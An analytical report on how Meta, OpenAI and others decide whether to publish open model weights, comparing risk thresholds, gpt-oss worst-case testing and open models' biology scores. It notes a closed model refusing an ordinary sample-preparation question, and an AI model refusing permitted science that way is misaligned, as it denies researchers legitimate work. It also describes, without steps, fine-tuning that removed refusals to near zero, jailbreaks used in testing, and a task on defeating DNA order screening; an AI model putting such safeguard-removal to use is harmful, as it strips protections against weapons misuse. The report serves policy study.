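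Elsewhere the new version is stricter. A model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as a material factor in the outcome. The policy also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any that is probably as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous. A model is no longer exempt because a competitor's model reached the same capabilities first.

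Meta also said that before publishing weights, it would assume attackers can train the model further, and would itself train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss in 2025. In hacking, a model that solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each, is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta will not deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete.

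Meta's baseline for comparison remains unclear. Its hacking scenarios compare an attacker's costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI. That baseline is fixed, which makes the rule absolute. But Meta's glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have the internet, textbooks "and existing AI models". With that control group, measured uplift shrinks whenever someone publishes a better model.

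### How other developers' conditions compare

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 and Meta) had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, and Nvidia and the coding company Magic had them only for halting development. Cohere had no conditions for halting either.

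The triggers differ mainly in the baseline they compare a model with. A model reaches OpenAI's high threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so neither company can excuse a dangerous model under these thresholds by pointing to a similar one that is already public, an argument that Meta's 2025 policy left room for.

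Similar wording also has different consequences for open and closed developers. Most of these conditions amount to a promise not to deploy until safeguards are adequate. A closed developer can meet that condition with classifiers, but classifiers do not protect published weights. A rule that a closed developer could meet with some weeks of engineering could therefore keep an open model unpublished for good. Meta had accepted a stricter constraint than its competitors, at least on paper, because it intended to publish its weights.

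None of the twelve companies was Chinese. The developers that went on to publish the strongest open models had made no comparable promise by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek's tiers for deciding what to release did not appear until a year later.

### What Meta published and what it kept

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Published |
| Llama 4, two smaller models | April 2025 | Published |
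| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | Withheld |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Published |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Withheld |

Llama 4 disappointed people. When Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Patel told him that Maverick, one of the two published models, ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes a later interview in which Zuckerberg conceded that Meta had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on". Meta hired new researchers and put them in a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

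Meta introduced the unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model was closed, though Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported from unnamed sources that Meta wanted to make sure, before publishing any weights, that some pieces stayed proprietary and that the models would not "add new levels of safety risk".

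In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to its threat scenarios. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 49.5%. Meta rated the hacking risk moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, while Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6.

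Meta then added refusal training, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining risk acceptable and launched the model in its Meta AI assistant. Misuse detection and user monitoring only work on a service that Meta controls, and outsiders can easily train refusals away once the weights are public. By Meta's own assessment, then, the April version of Muse Spark was not fit for open-weight release without further work.

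Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the steps that usually hold back an attacker, and the results in the report complicate this. The strongest open model outscored Muse Spark on the biological steps, 56.3% to 50.0%, and tied with it at 92.0% on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led only on the chemical steps, 66.7% to 53.3%. Publishing Muse Spark would have added little danger in biology under a relative rule, but under an absolute rule both it and the open model, which was already public, exceeded the limit.

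Meta resumed publishing weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Zuckerberg also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he said Meta would give its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them. But he told Axios he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about other people's specific fears, and he wrote that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

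Critics thought Zuckerberg was ignoring evidence that involved his own company. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described an 816-billion-parameter model for programming and long independent tasks. Meta gave it additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It also tested the model under another version of its policy, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and said the model met the thresholds for release.

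Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high risk in April, and its October announcement did not explain how a later version had become safe to publish. The open version may have had less biological knowledge to begin with. The extra training may have survived attempts to undo it, which would be a notable result. Or Meta may have accepted refusals as sufficient. Meta put detailed results in a separate model card and promised a full evaluation report later, so people could download the weights before they could read the complete case for releasing them.

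### Danger, money or competition

There is little sign that danger drove Meta's move towards closed models. If it had, one would expect Meta to cite a test result as its reason for withholding a model's weights. The closest example is Muse Spark's high-risk rating, but Meta used that rating to explain why the assistant needed safeguards, and did not give it as the reason for keeping the weights. Meta also began moving towards closed models in 2025, before Muse Spark existed, and it published a version of the model in October despite the rating.

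Commercial motives explain more of Meta's record than safety does. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says that after Llama underwhelmed, Meta began to favour models "it could keep proprietary and charge users for access". The sources who spoke to Axios in April mentioned keeping some pieces proprietary as well as safety. Meta attached limited commercial terms to the licence for Muse Spark Open, and it sells subscriptions to Muse, a personal agent launched in September. Zuckerberg could more easily argue in 2024 that publishing a model gave away little advantage, because Meta had less to sell then.

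Competition helps to explain why Meta retreated from open release and later returned to it. Meta had fallen behind, and it had to rebuild its research staff first. Axios reported in August that Meta would resume open releases now that the new unit was running. By then Chinese companies led in open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions that benefit "foreign labs". This is close to State of AI's prediction that a major developer would open a strong model and cite American competitiveness. Forecasters had expected competition to keep open release going, and it seems to have brought Meta back to it.

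Safety may still have played some part. Meta keeps Muse Wonder, its more advanced model, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, referred to reasons of security and performance. That explanation is vague, and performance is not a safety reason. A company's strongest model is also usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable, so a company would keep it closed whether it was worried about safety or profit. Meta also does not seem to have a fixed threshold in mind for withholding weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. The same month, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that it was "quite dangerous" for other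 companies to train advanced models and not release them, while admitting that not everything Meta does is open source.

Meta no longer releases the weights of its best model, much as Brooks said of leading developers in 2025. That meets half of the test for a leaders' stop, but the evidence that Meta did this because of danger is too mixed to count it as a confirmation. The case would be stronger if Meta published a danger rating for Muse Wonder and said that it would have released the weights without that rating.

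## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing for the worst case

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran the fine-tuning test that Meta later wrote into its policy in April 2026. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which it published that August along with a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. It concluded that even a determined attacker could not make the larger model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and that the model added little to what open models could already do. Both conclusions were reasonable, but the judgments behind them were less clear-cut than OpenAI's summary suggests.

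### Two delays

OpenAI first planned to publish an open-weight model in June 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*, so the first delay was unrelated to danger. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but said the company could not deprecate it once it was released.

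OpenAI published both models on 5 August, about three weeks after the date it had missed. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have. The larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, in general ability but trailed the stronger o3.

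OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described the release as a way to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands and to help allied countries build on democratic values. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) added that OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology private.

### The two questions OpenAI asked

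OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy for risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the level called High in any of them needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. In biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help novices. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

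The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of the three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two further questions that the company asked because it was going to publish the weights:

- Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached High in biology or hacking?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what open models could already do in biology?

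The Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuning did not bring the model to High, and OpenAI concluded that release would not significantly advance open models. The first conclusion applies an absolute standard, while the second depends on what other open models can do.

OpenAI applied the relative rule in addition to the High threshold. A model below High could still have failed by being much more dangerous than anything already public, so requiring a model to pass both tests is stricter than using either test alone.

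However, OpenAI did not commit to requiring both. Because both answers were no, the release of gpt-oss doesn't show what the company would do with a model that had reached High but was no more dangerous than a Chinese model anyone could download. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that under the framework, OpenAI may, in certain conditions, adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI's model would still count as High, but the company could set weaker requirements for deploying it.

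### Training a model to be dangerous

Developers had often estimated the risk of an open model by counting how many harmful requests it refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on the gpt-oss tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures the model as released, although an attacker can change it. In one of their tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on detailed questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer. With its refusals removed, it scored above 60%.

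OpenAI's alternative is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to be as harmful as possible before anyone else can. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the desired kind of answer. A first round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without making it less capable in general.

They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material, including some aimed at its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release either version.

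The researchers imagined an attacker with a skilled team, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such a team could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers also assumed the attacker had OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

### Biology results

The main comparisons were with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with the strongest open models of the time. These were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese. The scores below are percentages from Papernotes' machine-made summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and the expert figures are OpenAI's.

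| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 80 |
| Long questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 36.4 |

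The tacit knowledge test covers knowledge that specialists pick up from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what has gone wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench does the same for procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work. These procedures are not available online, so a model cannot have memorised them.

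After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on the two tests of knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead on tacit knowledge and OpenAI's model card shows o3 ahead, but the difference is too small to matter. On the two troubleshooting tests, gpt-oss scored 11 and 6.5 points below o3, and both models scored below the experts. Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and adding web search. The specialist biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points.

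SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. On virology troubleshooting, however, Papernotes lists 42.2% for gpt-oss with only its refusals removed and 36.4% after the full biology training, against 44.8% for a search service apparently built on DeepSeek's model. The test had 101 questions, so the six-point gap between the two gpt-oss versions could be chance. Still, the version OpenAI built to represent the worst case was probably not the worst case in virology, the subject that worries people most.

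### Hacking results

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. Given twelve attempts at each professional-level challenge, the version fine-tuned for hacking scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the ordinary model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks that required an attack from start to finish. No model broke into any of them unaided, though Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could break into all five.

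OpenAI found little capability that fine-tuning could unlock. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and web search helped in only 4% of attempts. When the model failed, it was usually because of general weaknesses in how it worked, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

Other ways of improving the model's performance raised its scores by at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, while someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

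This was good evidence that gpt-oss could not hack at a dangerous level, but a poor guide to later open models, because developers were already working to make all their models better at long independent tasks. Four months later, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI had warned its next models would probably reach High in hacking, mainly because they could work on their own for longer.

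### Was o3 a good yardstick?

OpenAI had not published a score that a model must reach to count as High. It argued that gpt-oss was below High because o3 was below High and gpt-oss was no better than o3. This argument depends on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High, which was a close call. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Greenblatt had put the chance that o3 exceeded companies' danger thresholds at about 35%. In July 2025, while the gpt-oss release was on hold, OpenAI launched a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as High in biology.

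The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended largely on its weakness at laboratory troubleshooting. One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not. Without it, o3 would have exceeded every expert baseline in the original set. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, and o3 and gpt-oss fell below the experts on that test too, so the finding did not depend on ProtocolQA alone. The later laboratory trial, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices, also suggests that OpenAI was right to give practical skills so much weight.

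METR's main complaint was that nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's threshold for High capability. METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, safeguards and possible attacks together. When METR pressed further, OpenAI said that it had fixed thresholds for biology internally in advance, but did not share or explain them.

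METR's independence had limits too. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement. In discussing these criteria, it had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI had it remove that reference. METR said its conclusions did not change. OpenAI had asked it only about the test methods, and METR gave no opinion on whether the company should publish the weights.

An absolute rule is supposed to prevent a developer from moving the limit to allow a release. If the limit is secret, outsiders have to take the developer's word that it didn't move. OpenAI may well have kept to its threshold for gpt-oss, and it has treated later closed models as High, so the rule has some force. But OpenAI didn't publish enough for a competitor to copy the rule.

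OpenAI also applied the same threshold to its open model as it uses for closed ones. Tse and colleagues have since argued for a stricter threshold for open models, partly because outsiders can improve them. Malicious fine-tuning addresses this reason by measuring the model after it has been improved, but it doesn't account for how many people would have the improved model.

### How hard OpenAI tried

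Such a test can only show that the researchers failed to make the model dangerous, and someone with better methods or more time might succeed. OpenAI's estimate was probably too high for most attackers, who had weaker training methods and less expertise than the company. Assembling some of the biology material also took more skill than a novice would have. Extra computing brought little benefit, which suggests that the researchers were near the limit of their approach.

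Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches might do better. They had fairly little training material, and it left out some skills and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, while other researchers had got better results by having several copies of a model divide up a task. They also did not try to restore the biology knowledge that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

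That last omission may matter less than it appears. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which those datasets had not been halved. The researchers concluded that an attacker might gain little by putting the material back. But the similar scores also mean that this filtering did not make gpt-oss noticeably safer.

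The test was also limited by the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker. METR pointed out that it did not cover a company with more money, such as a biotechnology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker would then start from a much better biology model without having paid for the retraining. Training methods also keep improving while the released weights of gpt-oss stay the same, so a test from the summer of 2025 cannot measure what the methods of 2027 will get out of the model.

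Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so its release decision did not rely on refusals.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models depended partly on good timing. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It then concluded that open models had caught up enough for gpt-oss to make no significant difference.

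The newcomers changed the results on the four tests in the table less than this suggests. Kimi K2 narrowed the gap on tacit knowledge from 7 points to about 1. DeepSeek's model was already ahead on the long questions, and it remained the closest open competitor on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned gpt-oss still led the best open competitor by more than 7 points, and even the ordinary version was ahead by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues conceded that release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". OpenAI gave no figure for how large an increase would have been too large.

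OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned only their own model, and they tested the Chinese models without web search, using jailbreaks to get past refusals. With the same treatment, the Chinese models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less by comparison. So the conclusion that the marginal risk was small is sounder than the conclusion that gpt-oss was safely below High.

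The episode shows how quickly a rule that compares a new model with existing ones can loosen. Two competitors published models within a few weeks, and a release that had looked like an advance in at least one respect no longer did. Wallace and colleagues recognized that many small steps could add up to a danger, and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk.

### What OpenAI has published since

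At the end of the paper, the researchers also warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe release would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and called for society to become more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

OpenAI's closed models have since moved in that direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July, treats all three models in the family as High in both biology and hacking, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new flagship had reached Critical in hacking, the level above High, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was also preparing another version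 of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the threshold that gpt-oss had to stay below may change.

OpenAI's open releases have been much more modest. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two versions of gpt-oss that check whether text breaks a policy the user supplies. The company released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information, in April 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) described it as part of an effort to give developers tools for building AI safely. OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss.

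This is what one would expect if OpenAI were applying its absolute rule. Even its cheapest models now count as High, and OpenAI accepts that level only with safeguards that it would lose by releasing the weights. But OpenAI also kept its language models closed for years before any of them came near High, and it has an obvious commercial interest in doing so. Its public position doesn't settle the matter either. In July 2026 it signed the open letter in favour of American open models, but an Axios article that month was headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The missing successor would be evidence of a stopping point only if OpenAI had built a model for open release, tested it and then withheld it as too dangerous.

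Like Meta, the American developer Thinking Machines has adopted part of OpenAI's approach, using marginal risk in its release rules. The comparison with existing models is much easier to copy than the fine-tuning, which takes specialist data, skilled staff and a lot of computing. The survey by Paskov and colleagues, which ran to April 2026, suggests that evaluations suited to models anyone can modify were still rare.

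## Open models at the biology scores that made closed developers add safeguards

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, less than three weeks after it began treating one of its closed products as a serious biological risk. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May. Both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had proof. Open-weight models matched the closed ones on several biology tests that summer and continued to improve, and developers kept publishing them.

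### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as the first model the company deployed under its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft. The announcement came on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's policy requires these protections if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Opus 4 fell under the second condition. Anthropic wrote, "We have not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections".

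Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4, under its ordinary protections. In a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, and those with Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes these results in its list of studies.

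Under the ASL-3 standard, classifiers check requests and answers as people use the model, and more than 100 security controls protect the weights from theft by criminal or terrorist groups. A company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model gives up both protections.

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, as eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reported. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks. Fortune (2025) described it as the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI used wording close to Anthropic's, writing that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice".

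The test results alone did not require OpenAI to add safeguards. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier OpenAI models. It was better than those models at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but not as good as the experts. Seven outside specialists thought it could do in minutes research that would take a graduate student days, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set a partly trained person back by months.

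OpenAI's main reason was that several recent gains, each of which looked minor by itself, could together push a model over the High threshold. Its previous models had already been close to it. Considering the gains together avoids the gradual increase in risk that a relative rule permits.

An open model that matched Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent on a particular test had reached a level at which two leading developers were no longer willing to release a model without extra protection. It had not crossed a formal threshold, because neither company published a test score that would automatically trigger safeguards.

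### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with practising virologists. Its questions cover laboratory methods and failed experiments, and focus on knowledge that people usually gain through lab work. SecureBio left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures skills that someone working on a harmless virus would also need.

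In the format evaluators normally use, each question comes with four to ten statements. A model scores a point only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026). The scoring rule makes that gap look larger than it is, because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If every question had five statements and a person judged each one independently, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22%, because 0.74 to the fifth power is 0.22. Someone who judged 85% correctly would score 44%. On those assumptions, a moderate improvement in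 judging each statement doubles the experts' score, though such an improvement still matters in a procedure with many steps.

SecureBio released a revised version with 279 questions in July 2026. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but experts did about equally well on both.

### How the open models scored

In the gpt-oss tests of summer 2025, a few months after OpenAI released o3, open models came within two points of o3's virology score. They still did worse than o3 at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

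The fullest comparison since then comes from the American developer Reflection AI, which tested 13 open-weight models for the release of its first model, Beam. On the text-only VCT questions, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the highest score, 56.4%. Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 50.5%. These are more than twice the experts' score. Reflection AI also ran three other SecureBio tests:

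| Test | Subject | Human experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52.0% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | About 31% | 61.0% | Beam, 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | About 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
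| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | About 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The comparison with people is approximate because on two of the tests the experts answered only questions matched to their fields, while the models answered every question. A jury of three open models graded the World-Class Biology answers. Reflection AI did not test any closed models, but Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 49.5% on virology troubleshooting. Even allowing for different sets of questions, the best open models of 2026 scored well above o3's virology result from spring 2025.

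Open models had also caught up on some tasks that require software tools. In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent had scored perfectly in nearly every run of a DNA design task. By November 2026, three open models passed on every attempt that Reflection AI counted, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten problems at least once. A second task tests whether a model can defeat the screening of DNA orders. The best open model, Kimi K3, averaged 46.2% on it, and Beam averaged 27.9%. Both tasks belong to a set that *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes, on which leading models already match or exceed human experts. Each task has only ten problems, so small differences between models mean little.

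Most of the open models did not reliably refuse dangerous requests, even before anyone had tampered with them. On SecureBio's test of 398 high-risk biology requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%.

Closed developers' safeguards sometimes block ordinary science. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compared models on a question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded the best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, and the report from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. With one question and one judge, the comparison is weak evidence about quality, but it shows why a biologist with no interest in weapons might object if open models disappeared.

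### What the developers said about biology

OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI each tested their models for biological risk and reported their conclusions. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below its High threshold. Meta could not rule out that the original Muse Spark would contribute to an attack, and published the weights of a later version six months afterwards.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, the rating it uses when a model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. It had trained Beam to refuse harmful requests and had filtered personal data and sexual content out of the training text, but it postponed filters for particular kinds of harm until later models.

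Most other developers of open models have published much less, and most open-weight families did poorly in Paskov and colleagues' survey of testing practices. Outsiders have filled part of the gap. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Reflection AI tested its competitors' models, but their results came after the weights were public.

The best closed developers now do far more than run question sets. The biology results in the GPT-6.2 system card run from page 7 to page 22 (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). In one test, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it carried out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests may reveal dangers that the VCT misses, and no open model has to pass them before release.

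### Trials with people

Several trials have gone beyond test scores and measured uplift in people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the main ones in biology:

| Trial | Participants | Work | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
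| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | Somewhat better, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 0.79 times the completion rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The last two results measure different things, although they look contradictory. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues solved problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. A more skilled user might have gained more.

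Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of them with models.

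With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its organisers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval in the table is also wide, ranging from models cutting the completion rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

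Results for the separate tasks slightly favour the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tracked 22 steps, and more people in the model group reached each of 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

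Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

People who already have training may benefit more. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. No published trial has measured how much a model helps experts in a real laboratory, although a little help would probably make experts dangerous before anyone else.

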